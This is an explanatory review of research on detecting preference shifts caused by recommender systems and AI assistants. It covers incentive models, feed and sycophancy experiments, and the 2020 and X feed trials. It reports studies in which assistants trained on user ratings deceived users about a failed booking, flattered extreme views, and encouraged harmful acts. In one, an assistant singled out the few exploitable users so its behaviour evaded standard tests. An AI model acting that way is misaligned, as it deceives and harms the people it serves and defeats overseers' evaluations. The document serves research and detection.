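# Detecting preference shifts caused by AI assistants: lessons from research on recommender systems

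## What a preference shift is and how one could be detected

A preference shift is a lasting change in what a person believes, likes or judges to be good. Age, schooling, friendships and work all cause such changes. The worry is that software used daily by millions of people might cause some too, without the users or even the makers noticing. An induced shift is the part of a change that would not have happened without the system. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) applied the term to recommenders.

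A recommender system selects and orders items such as posts, videos and films for each user, usually by predicted engagement. A conversational assistant is a chatbot that runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate text. People use it for answers, advice, drafts and company. For more than a decade, researchers have tried to find out whether recommenders change their users. Assistants are newer and there is less evidence about them, but many of the problems that made the recommender research hard to interpret can recur in studies of assistants.

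### How the two kinds of system work

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), an overview that draws on the experience of engineers at large platforms, describes how these systems usually choose what to show. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. A fast filter then cuts the remaining pool, which may hold billions of items, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A slower model scores each candidate, mainly by predicting how likely the user is to click on it, share it or spend a long time looking at it. The system combines these predictions using weights chosen by engineers, adds other signals such as the credibility of the source, and ranks the candidates by score, often with a final adjustment for variety. The platform logs what the user does next and uses the log to help train the models that make later predictions.

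Current systems still follow the loop of predicting, ranking, logging and retraining. The ranking code that X published in January 2026 orders posts by their predicted probability of engagement, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. Engagement here means behaviour in ordinary use that operators take as a sign of value. But clicks and views over-represent quick, reactive responses, as *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) points out, so a system can become very good at predicting them while learning little about what people want on reflection.

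Preference shifts are harder to detect with an assistant than with a recommender because the assistant writes new text in response to the user's own written request. A recommender's log lists known items that a researcher can look up and label, but somebody has to read and classify an assistant's answers. The request also contains the user's own opinions, so it can be difficult to tell whether the assistant influenced the user or followed their lead. Some assistants also remember earlier conversations. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that serve one user over a long period, uses invented histories in which the user picks up new preferences, modifies some and drops others. Developers can therefore already test how well an assistant keeps up with a changing user, but this doesn't show whether the assistant caused any of the change.

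People's reactions also shape assistants, but in a different way. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes how assistants are commonly trained. A model first learns from a large body of text, and developers then adjust it, partly by rewarding the kinds of answer that people prefer. Those preferences can favour agreement or flattery over accuracy, a tendency known as sycophancy.

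### Where the worry began

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the best-known version of this worry in the 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Russell argued that an algorithm set to maximise clicks can do better if, instead of just showing people what they already like, it can "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". Once the system can predict what someone will click on, it can show them more of it. Russell added that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

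Others repeated the claim as settled fact. The introduction to 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, a podcast interview with Russell, stated that the algorithms had learned to raise viewing time by changing users' beliefs and values. Russell was more guarded in an interview for the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022), saying that algorithms had learned to manipulate people "at least according to the mathematical models" he and others had built, and that the facts were hidden in the companies' own data.

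The claim matters for AI safety because of the remedy the same book proposes, which is to make machines uncertain about what people want. Such a machine has an incentive to ask before it acts and to let people switch it off, since their wish to do so is evidence that something is wrong. This is one version of correction-based safety, which means keeping AI safe by having people notice its errors and then fix, retrain or stop it. Every version relies on people still being able to recognise an error.

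In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Zach Freitas-Groff (zdgroff, 2021) accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell described, but doubted that existing ones did. He reasoned that making people more predictable is hard, and that any gain from it would be negligible compared with random noise and the gain from showing people what they already want to click on. He also distinguished changes in information from changes in preference. Someone who discovers a new YouTube channel will probably click on its later videos, but may want exactly what they wanted before.

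The replies contained arguments, anecdotes and one engineering paper. There was no experiment among them that had measured users' preferences before and after. The paper showed that Facebook had tried using reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and reward, to adjust its notifications. The commenter who found it thought the method implied at least some short-term planning and became more worried, but could not tell whether the system could influence preferences. Another commenter offered a simpler explanation: people click on extreme content, so a system that maximises clicks shows them more of it, and they may become more extreme as a by-product. If so, training would favour the same system even if extreme content did not make people more predictable. A third objected that the algorithm's "intention" did not matter if changing users was a good way to score well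 in training.

That last exchange concerns the incentive, which later authors have modelled formally. Freitas-Groff's own proposal is more useful for detection. He proposed exposing one group to a recommender and keeping another away from it, then putting both in the same environment to see whether the first had become more predictable. He thought the result might be null and conceded that the design could not distinguish a change in preferences from the effect of new information.

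### Four things that can change

Part of the trouble in that thread was that one word covered several different things. *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) found the same trouble in the academic literature, where almost every paper defined its subject differently. It suggested measuring three things separately: what a system shows, what people engage with, and what people think. Studies of systems that give advice should also measure how well people judge.

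One example can illustrate all four. Sharma and colleagues imagine a person who must decide whether to support a development that would clear a local forest. Suppose she uses a video feed and an AI assistant. The content she sees may change first. The feed shows more clips about jobs and fewer about wildlife, and the assistant's answers focus on the economic case. Her choices may change next. She watches the clips about jobs to the end, and she asks the assistant to draft a comment for the public consultation and sends it unedited. None of this proves that she has changed her mind. In one variant that Sharma and colleagues describe, the person still values the forest but was short of time and sent a comment that doesn't reflect her view.

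Her beliefs and likings change if she comes to think that the site is degraded scrubland when it actually shelters endangered species, or if she has the facts right but now thinks economic need should come before preserving the forest. Her judgment can change separately. A year later, she might be worse than she used to be at checking a claim about a different site, or at noticing what an answer leaves out, even if her opinion of the forest hasn't changed.

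Studies tend to measure whichever of these is easiest. Researchers have used programs that simulate users on YouTube and TikTok, and found that the platforms serve them more of what they "watch". This is good evidence about what a system shows, but not about how it affects beliefs, because the programs have no beliefs. Stray and colleagues concluded that each step in the loop from clicks to recommendations to beliefs and back to clicks had support in at least some setting, but that the effects were mostly small or dependent on context, and that the measures differed too much for anyone to connect the findings across steps.

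Asking people directly is the usual way to measure beliefs and likings, but it has its own problems. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, define a preference broadly, as any mental process, conscious or not, that produces a sense of liking or disliking. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, divide preferences into layers that run from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values. The resident's taste in clips might change in a week while her values last for decades, so researchers have to specify which layer they are measuring. Kanwal and Tran also review evidence that people often form a preference only when asked for it, which means a questionnaire can cause some of the change it records. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear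 the matching death rate.

### Learning and manipulation can look the same

A change in preferences is often good. In the World Economic Forum interview, Russell gave the example that reading the *Financial Times* changes a person's preferences. He said that people generally welcome the changes that come from university and travel and condemn those that come from brainwashing and cults, and he admitted that nobody had a good rule for the cases in between.

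Franklin and colleagues offer two tests, based on people's preferences about their own preferences and about how those preferences form. Someone may be prejudiced and wish not to be, for example. If the resident changed her mind after hearing about a new survey of the forest from the assistant and checking it, she would probably stand by the change. If she changed it because every answer for six months left out the wildlife, she would probably reject the change on finding out. Losing a skill doesn't necessarily count against a system. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS.

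It is hard to decide whether to judge a preference shift by the person's earlier preferences or their later ones. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the system's first push at −100, but once he has changed, he rates each later push at +100. Over more than two steps, a system that adds up the ratings as they come in does best by converting him. Most readers side with the original Bob. But if the conspiracy theories are replaced with a demanding course of study, which Bob dreads beforehand and treasures afterwards, sympathy shifts to the later Bob. The mathematics is identical in both cases, so Carroll and colleagues doubt that mathematical structure alone can always determine which preferences to judge by.

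Likewise, an experiment might establish that an assistant moved residents six points towards the development without showing whether they had learned something. To find out, researchers would need to know whether the assistant's answers were accurate and reasonably complete, and whether people understood what was influencing them. People's later approval of the shift is weak evidence, because the shift itself may have led them to approve. Observing people for longer does not remove the ambiguity. *Moral Change or Noise? (2025)* examines repeated judgments about who should receive a donor kidney and finds drift that could come from people working out what they think, and other variation that could be inconsistency.

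### What an experiment can and cannot tell

*Boosting metacognition in entangled human-AI interaction to navigate cognitive-behavioral drift* (2026) defines drift as a gradual, often unnoticed move away from a baseline, towards a state that would not typically arise on its own. The baseline is hard to establish because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the system. Researchers need to use other people to estimate the condition they can't observe.

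Comparing users with non-users is not enough to show that an AI assistant changed people's preferences, because the two groups may have differed beforehand. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked 1,894 people to choose between an AI and a human stranger as a partner for talking about an emotional experience. Before any conversation, those who chose the AI rated it as less judgmental than a human by 1.9 points on the rating scale, while the gap was 0.06 points among those who chose the human. A later survey of the two groups would have found a large difference that the AI did not cause. Random assignment addresses this problem by letting chance decide who uses the AI, so that earlier differences tend to even out between the groups.

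Shi and colleagues also ran a trial with OpenAI, in which 981 people were asked to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. Participants were randomly assigned personal, non-personal or open topics. Over the month, the share who would choose an AI for talking about personal matters rose from 25.4% to 31.9%. Other events in those weeks could explain that rise, so the comparison between topics is more informative. The share rose by 11.6 points in the personal group and 9.5 in the open group, and fell by 1.2 in the non-personal group. However, the share at the start was 31.6% in the personal group and 20.2% in the non-personal group, a larger gap than chance usually produces in groups of that size. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's first answers, but the gap is still a reason to repeat the trial. Also, everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so it measures the effect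 of the topic. Measuring the effect of the assistant itself would take a group without it, or a holdout group, meaning randomly chosen users whom a company keeps on an older version or without some feature.

An intention-to-treat effect is the difference between randomly assigned groups, whether or not people followed their instructions. Dropping those who did not would reintroduce self-selection, because they probably differ from those who did. But keeping them dilutes the measured effect. If half of a group never opens the app, and the app affects only those who do, the measured effect is half the effect on actual users. A good study therefore also records exposure, meaning how much of the relevant content each person encountered.

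To compare results across questionnaires, researchers divide an effect by the standard deviation (SD), the usual spread of answers in a population. The rise of 6.5 points is about 0.15 SD on that measure. Shi and colleagues report 0.12 because they divide by the spread of individual changes instead, and small differences like this are common between studies. If answers follow a bell curve, 0.15 SD means that a random person from the shifted group would outscore one from the unshifted group about 54 times in 100. No one would notice a difference that small among friends, but across a hundred million users, a rise of 6.5 points would be 6.5 million people.

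A 95% confidence interval shows how precise an estimate is. If the study were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. For the rise of 6.5 points, the published figures imply an interval of roughly 3 to 10 points.

When such a range includes zero, researchers report no detectable effect. This is evidence of no effect only if the range is narrow enough to exclude every shift large enough to matter, but readers often take it that way regardless. In the open-topic group, the share who would choose a human for personal matters fell from 80.5% to 75.1%, while in the non-personal group it fell from 83.1% to 81.6%. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. It may have been chance, or a real loss of several points that a trial of this size could not detect. Smaller trials are even more likely to miss a real effect.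 For their laboratory experiments, Shi and colleagues calculated that 64 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of half an SD. A trial of that size would miss a shift of 0.15 SD more than four times in five.

Even a large randomised trial can miss effects. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 studies in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, and they warn of spillover, in which people in the control group pick up the system's influence from users around them. This can make the two groups look alike. Some effects also outlast their cause, a property called hysteresis, so a trial that takes a system away may find little change. Both problems complicate the experimental record on recommenders, which is mixed. Stray and colleagues add that an average effect close to zero can hide a large effect on a few people, and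 that a trial of a few weeks may end before a slow effect on many people has built up.

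## How training on user feedback can reward changing the user

An experiment can detect a preference shift without explaining it. Knowing whether a system's training rewards such shifts helps researchers decide which users, topics and training methods to examine first. Russell's claim that software can get more clicks by changing people rests on a short mathematical argument that applies equally to an assistant that learns from its users' ratings.

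### The argument in symbols

Write uₜ for a user's preferences at step t, and aₜ for what the system shows or says at that step. The function r(uₜ, aₜ) gives the feedback that follows, such as a click or a thumbs-up. Training for the long run looks for the way of choosing actions that makes this expected total as large as possible:

E[ r(u₁, a₁) + γ r(u₂, a₂) + γ² r(u₃, a₃) + … ]

E means the average over chance, and γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later feedback counts. Preferences change too, partly in response to the system:

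uₜ₊₁ = f(uₜ, aₜ) + chance

Each action the system takes affects the total feedback it receives, both immediately and by influencing the preferences that determine all later feedback. A click adds the same amount to that total whether the system found something the user already liked or changed what the user likes.

Suppose the resident who is deciding about the forest clicks on 50% of the wildlife clips in her feed and 30% of the clips of neighbours shouting at each other about the development. Suppose also that one shouting clip draws her into the quarrel and raises her probability of clicking on the next one to 80%. These invented numbers are enough to compare every two-step plan.

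| First clip | Second clip | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Wildlife | Wildlife | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Wildlife | Shouting | 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 |
| Shouting | Wildlife | 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 |
| Shouting | Shouting | 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 |

If later clicks count in full (γ = 1), the best plan is to shift her preferences. Compared with showing two wildlife clips, this loses 0.2 clicks at the first step and gains 0.3 at the second, so it is better whenever γ is above two-thirds. A myopic system, which counts only the current step (γ = 0), shows her wildlife both times because 0.5 is more than 0.3. If the change lasts, the advantage of shifting her grows with a longer horizon. Over ten steps with γ = 1, wildlife clips get 5.0 clicks and shouting clips get 0.3 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.5.

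But the result depends on the numbers. If one shouting clip raised her interest to only 60%, the shifting plan would average 0.9 clicks, and showing two wildlife clips would be better. The incentive matters in practice only if training counts later feedback, the system's output can change preferences, the later gain from changing them exceeds the early loss, and training is good enough to find this strategy.

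### Short-sighted systems can shift people too

An obvious remedy is to keep the system myopic, so that it isn't rewarded for changing users now to benefit later, but users may change anyway. In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025) analysed a recommender that treats tastes as fixed while its recommendations are changing them. In their model, the system can polarise its users without planning to, and the risk is greater if it mostly recommends its current best guess and rarely tries anything else. One commenter on Freitas-Groff's post had described this by-product.

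It can also be hard to keep a system myopic. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed this with a small game that a program plays against its past self. Defecting earns the program half a point more in the current round, while cooperating earns it a full point more in the next round. Always defecting averages −0.5 a round and always cooperating averages 0, but a myopic program should still defect because it ignores the next round.

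Ordinary learning algorithms mostly defected. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer layer of training that runs many copies of the program side by side and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate, although the rewards were the same and each copy still learned only from its current reward. The outer layer had selected copies that happened to invest in the future. One standard algorithm, Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, failed even without the outer layer, continuing to cooperate 80–90% of the time in three of five runs.

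Cooperation is harmless in this game, but in a feed the equivalent investment could be changing the reader. In a simulated news service, the outer layer made click predictions more accurate and also made readers' interests drift faster and further. Krueger and colleagues had built the drift into the simulation, so the result is evidence about training methods, not about real readers. They tried to prevent the effect by rotating the programs among separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own investment. This worked in the small tests but not in the news simulation.

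Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden when it exists but the learner behaves as if it did not. A change to the training can lead the learner to act on that incentive, even if the stated goal stays the same. Similarly, a company that compares several versions of a feed and keeps whichever earned the most engagement over a month might select for versions that change users, even if every version optimizes only for the next click. Krueger and colleagues didn't test that case, but it suggests that an audit should cover how the company chooses between versions as well as the objective in the code.

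### A simulated feed that learned to polarise

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, distinguished between a system having an opportunity to shift users and using it. The opportunity exists if a recommendation can affect a user's opinions and those opinions can affect later rewards. A system uses it if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from what the same training would have produced if recommendations could not affect preferences. This definition helps with detection because it specifies a comparison, whereas a shift in users alone does not show that the system used the opportunity.

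Kasirzadeh and Evans tested the idea with a simulated feed that recommends 30 political articles one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. In the simulation, articles from the opposing side make partisan users more partisan, a rule based loosely on research into social media.

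After training with Q-learning, the system used roughly the first quarter of the session to identify which side a partisan user was on. It then showed mostly articles from the opposing side, which the user seldom clicked on. In the second half, it showed articles from the user's own side, and the user clicked on them. It did not do this to the centrist user, whom it could not polarise.

A much cruder rule, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then kept to whichever source had done best, earned about as much. Kasirzadeh and Evans found it worrying that training repeatedly settled on polarising users when a harmless alternative was nearly as good. But they had deliberately chosen a form of Q-learning that provably approaches the best policy, however small its advantage, and had trained it in a very small simulation with little noise. Platforms have far noisier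 data and use methods without that guarantee. So the experiment shows that training can find a small gain from shifting users, but it doesn't answer Freitas-Groff's objection that in practice the data would be too noisy for training to detect the gain.

### Predicting a shift before release

In their 2022 paper on induced shifts, Carroll and colleagues tried to find a way to measure the problem before a company releases a new system. Their method starts from logs of what earlier systems offered each user and what the user chose. The logs do not record preferences, so the method assumes that the better an item fits someone's current preferences, the more likely they are to pick it. A neural network then learns to infer each user's next preferences from their history, without being given the correct answers. Training adjusts the network until the preferences it infers, combined with this assumption,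 predict the choices people made.

The trained network can then stand in for the users. The new system offers a set of items, the network simulates a choice, and that choice is added to the history for the next round. Repeating this many times forecasts how preferences would change under the new system.

The forecast needs something to compare it with. Carroll and colleagues use two references, which they call "safe shifts": the preferences a user started with, and those the user would have developed with a feed that picks items at random. If sₜ stands for the reference preferences, the distance from them is

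D = the sum over all steps of E[ r(uₜ, aₜ) − r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

D is how much more the recommendations are worth to the user's shifted self than to the user in the reference. For the resident, two shouting clips are worth 1.1 to her shifted self and 0.6 to her original self, so D is 0.5. For two wildlife clips, D is 0.

The last step is to train the system on a combined score:

r(uₜ, aₜ) + w₁ r(u₁, aₜ) + w₂ r(nₜ, aₜ)

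Here u₁ is the user's starting preferences, nₜ is the user's preferences under a random feed, and w₁ and w₂ are weights. If both weights are 1 and a random feed would not have changed the resident's tastes, wildlife clips score 1.0 + 1.0 + 1.0 = 3.0 and shouting clips score 1.1 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.3, so there is no longer an incentive to shift her tastes.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose choices were more predictable with some preferences than with others, so a system could gain by shifting users toward the more predictable preferences. The scores below are session totals, averaged over 1,000 sessions.

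| System | Judged by current preferences | Judged by starting preferences | Judged by preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run system without a penalty scored best on engagement, the only one of the three measures that engagement data provide, and worst on the other two. The myopic system also shifted people's preferences, though less. The penalty worked, but it cut the long-run system's engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. That is below the engagement of the myopic system without a penalty, so a company using the penalty would have lost all the engagement it gained by planning ahead.

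Those figures come from runs in which Carroll and colleagues gave the method the true rules of the simulated users. In practice, the method would have to rely on the learned network, which ranked the systems correctly but overestimated the worst one's score. For an unpenalised long-run system trained on the network's simulated users, the network estimated a score of 1.48 by the random-feed reference, but the true score was −1.83. The method could therefore have badly misled someone using it to judge whether a system was safe in absolute terms.

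The assumed link between preferences and choices is another weak point. Different preferences can lead to the same clicks, so it's impossible to tell from the logs alone which ones a person has. In one test, the estimates stayed fairly accurate even though the assumed link was somewhat wrong, and poor predictions of choices gave some warning of the error. But Carroll and colleagues use "preference" to mean whatever drives the next choice, which may be very different from what a person values over years.

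The choice of reference is debatable too. If the reference is a person's starting preferences, the method penalises even preference changes that come from learning. A random feed also influences people, and in the simulation it moved their preferences in the opposite direction from the trained systems. The right reference for an assistant is even less clear, since random answers to questions are useless. An older or more neutral version of the assistant might work, but it would have its own influence. Choosing a reference also partly settles whose preferences should count after a shift.

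Earlier systems may already have changed the people whose behavior is in the logs. Carroll and colleagues propose a second network that uses someone's later choices to estimate what they were like at the start. It can recover only information that the logs still contain, and its forecasts become less reliable the more a new system differs from those that produced the logs.

### A campaign that retrained a real feed

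The theory depends on recommenders learning from behaviour that they caused. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, report strong evidence that this happens. In the spring of 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a week-long campaign in which 28 celebrities urged viewers to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking of these clips for each of a randomly chosen 10% of users until one appeared in that user's feed.

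Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the treated group with 100,000 from the control group. About 18% of the treated users received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control users. The campaign backfired. Late-night use was 14.75% higher in the treated group that week, and total use was 2.18% higher. Eight weeks after the campaign ended, late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

The feeds also changed, with more recommendations from categories that had tended to appear alongside celebrity videos and fewer from others, such as books and cars. Luo and colleagues conclude that the recommender had underestimated some people's interest in celebrities and related entertainment, and that data from the campaign corrected the estimate, so later feeds matched their interests better. On this account, people's tastes stayed the same.

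The experiment can't confirm that account, because it measured viewing and not attitudes. Treated users also became more likely to watch what the feed offered them in almost every category, which either better matching or a change in what people enjoy would explain. Oddly, the celebrity campaign raised games' share of recommendations by 3.9% in relative terms over the following eight weeks, but celebrity entertainment's by 0.6%, even though games started with twice the share. And if reminders caused the whole effect, people who saw one because of the campaign nearly doubled their late-night use that week. Such a large effect from one short clip is a good reason to repeat the experiment.

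The study suggests that before-and-after comparisons can be misleading when used to detect preference shifts. Both the user and the system may have changed after an intervention, and a log of clicks doesn't separate the two changes. Researchers would need to measure people's tastes separately or, as Freitas-Groff proposed, put both groups in the same environment.

### From clicks to ratings

Training an assistant on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings creates the same kind of incentive. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small open models, mainly Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from other language models playing the users. The assistant had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all the tests.

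An assistant trained on user feedback learned within a few rounds to encourage simulated therapy clients who wanted to go back to drugs or violence, because those clients rewarded support. When a booking tool failed, the assistant told users that the booking had succeeded. It also agreed with users' political views, however extreme.

In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users willing to reward harmful answers. The assistant learned to identify these users from their descriptions, and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were the same as before training. This is a serious problem for detection, because an average over all users or a test with generic questions could miss behaviour that only a few people see.

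Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples, even as three-quarters of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

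Most of this differs from the resident's case, however. The therapy and political conversations lasted a single turn, so the assistant earned its reward by telling users what they already wanted to hear, without needing to change them. It had real influence only in the setting where users asked for advice about a risky act, such as trying smoking. There, the assistant played down the dangers, the user went ahead and enjoyed it, and the later ratings were higher. Williams and colleagues describe that set-up as unrealistic. They also tried training over as many as ten steps and saw no clear increase in harm compared with one or two, which they attribute to unstable training. The experiments are therefore good evidence that ratings can reward flattery and deception, but much weaker evidence that ratings reward changing the user slowly.

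### What flattery does to people

Even if training rewards only flattery, the flattery could still shift people. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In three experiments with a total of 2,405 participants, a single interaction with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict.

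An earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), describes one of the experiments in detail. In that experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI for eight rounds. The experiment randomly assigned each person to an AI instructed to treat their behaviour as justified or to one instructed to treat it as unjustified. Afterwards, people in the first group rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale than people in the second, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise, make amends or change.

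Participants also rated the agreeable AI's answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. They described it as objective or fair about as often as the critical AI. Asking users whether an assistant is biased is therefore unlikely to reveal that it is too agreeable.

These figures compare an agreeable AI with a critical one that was instructed to treat the person's actions as "morally unacceptable". Some of the 1.04 points may come from the critical AI lowering people's confidence rather than the agreeable one raising it. A third group with a neutral AI, or a rating before the conversation, would have separated the two effects. Cheng and colleagues also took their measurements straight after the conversation, so the experiment shows a change in judgment about one quarrel, but not whether months of such conversations would produce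 a lasting preference shift.

The higher ratings are also direct evidence of a preference for agreement, which training can reinforce. Sharma and colleagues found a related pattern in real conversation logs, where users gave more approval to riskier exchanges.

### Where the evidence from real systems stops

Several parts of the argument have support outside simulations. Carroll and colleagues point to work at YouTube and Meta on recommenders that optimise for the long run, and Williams and colleagues cite accounts of companies retraining chatbots on user feedback. In the sleep campaign, a deployed feed's intervention changed what people did, and the feed then changed too. Experiments show that people reward agreement and that being agreed with affects their judgment, at least briefly.

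But in these studies, the only evidence that training rewards a system for changing its users comes from simulations, and in each one the researchers decided in advance how users could change. Even the origin of sycophancy is uncertain. Williams and colleagues note that earlier work had not established how much of it comes from training on feedback and how much was already in the text that models learn from.

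A company could adapt the comparison that Kasirzadeh and Evans define to test whether training gives an assistant an incentive to change its users. It could train one version to maximise ratings within each conversation and another to maximise ratings over several weeks, then give both the same requests from the same users. If the long-run version received lower ratings early on, and the users' later requests and ratings shifted in ways that made up for the loss, the company would have evidence that the incentive was affecting the assistant's behaviour. If the two versions behaved alike, any shift in users would more probably be a by-product, and changing the time horizon would not prevent it.

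## Why switching a system off does not show what switching it on did

Most people researchers want to study have already used the system for years, so the easiest experiment is to take it away from some of them, or change part of it, and see whether their opinions shift. Several of the largest experiments on recommenders did this during the 2020 US presidential election and found almost no effect on political opinions. In a later experiment on X, turning the algorithm on shifted some opinions, but turning it off did not. The 2020 results may therefore be weak evidence of what the feeds had done in earlier years.

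### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), a team of academics and researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran an experiment on both platforms for *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*. They randomly assigned some consenting users to a chronological feed, with the newest posts first. On Facebook, the experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. But the experiment found no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation.

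Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, kept the ranked feed but pushed down everything from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning. The experiment covered 23,377 people over the same three months. Like-minded sources supplied 53.7% of what the control group saw and 36.2% for the treated group. On a typical day, that meant 143 of 267 posts for the control group and 92 of 255 for the treated group.

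Nyhan and colleagues chose eight attitude measures in advance, including ideological extremity, belief in false claims and affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel about their own party and about the other one. Seven estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero. The eighth was 0.056 SD, which they also treat as a null result. They could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on every measure, so this is evidence of no effect rather than just a failure to detect one.

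A third experiment removed political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen users for the six weeks before the election. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports that, in samples of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, the removal had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation or turnout.

All three experiments removed something people had already been seeing. Nyhan and colleagues did so deliberately, because they thought it more ethical to reduce like-minded content than to increase it. They warned that reducing and increasing it might not have symmetrical effects, and that their design could not measure the effects of years of earlier use. They found no difference between people who had joined Facebook recently and those who had joined long before. This counts slightly against a slow build-up, but everyone in the sample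 already had an account, and a shift in the first few weeks of use would already have happened even for fairly recent members. Nyhan and colleagues suggested running longer experiments or studying new users.

### A comparison group that changed during the study

The chronological-feed experiment also had a problem with its control group, which used Facebook's ordinary ranking. Meta changed that ranking during the experiment, introducing 63 temporary "break-glass" measures around the election to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) noted that the original paper did not report these changes. Using another Meta dataset, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment.

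Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency measures caused the whole 24% drop and applied throughout the experiment, then without them the ranked feed's share would still have been about 22% lower than the chronological feed's. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, the measures affected only part of the experiment, and other events around the election also changed what people read. Guess and colleagues acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results.

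The criticism mainly concerns what people saw, but it also limits what the null result on attitudes can show. For part of the experiment, the chronological feed was compared with a version of the algorithm that emergency measures had made unusually cautious. Bagchi and colleagues note that Facebook later withdrew these measures. The measures are less of a problem for the like-minded experiment because both of its groups kept the ranked feed, so the measures affected both.

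A trial of an assistant could easily go wrong in the same way. If the company updates the model halfway through, the control group's experience changes and the trial no longer makes the intended comparison. Bagchi and colleagues observe that researchers register their plans in advance, but platforms don't register changes to their algorithms. Researchers would need at least a dated record of which model, instructions and features each group had.

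### Switching in both directions on X

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, could run their experiment without X's cooperation because X let users choose their feed in 2023. The algorithmic feed adds posts from accounts users don't follow and reorders the rest, while the chronological feed shows posts from accounts they do follow. The researchers recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov, asked which feed each person already used, and randomly assigned everyone to one of the two for about seven weeks. They paid people $2.50 for using the assigned feed and completing the final survey.

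Of the 4,965 people who completed that survey, about 85% said they had kept to the assigned feed always or most of the time. The main estimates are intention-to-treat effects, so they include the people who did not.

Before the experiment, 1,206 of these people had been using the chronological feed and 3,759 the algorithmic one. The experiment could therefore measure the effects of switching the algorithm on in the first group and off in the second. Some of the average answers at the end were as follows.

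| Feed before, then during the experiment | Priorities shared with Republicans | Investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | Anti-Zelensky sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological, then chronological | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Chronological, then algorithmic | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Algorithmic, then algorithmic | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% |
| Algorithmic, then chronological | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% |

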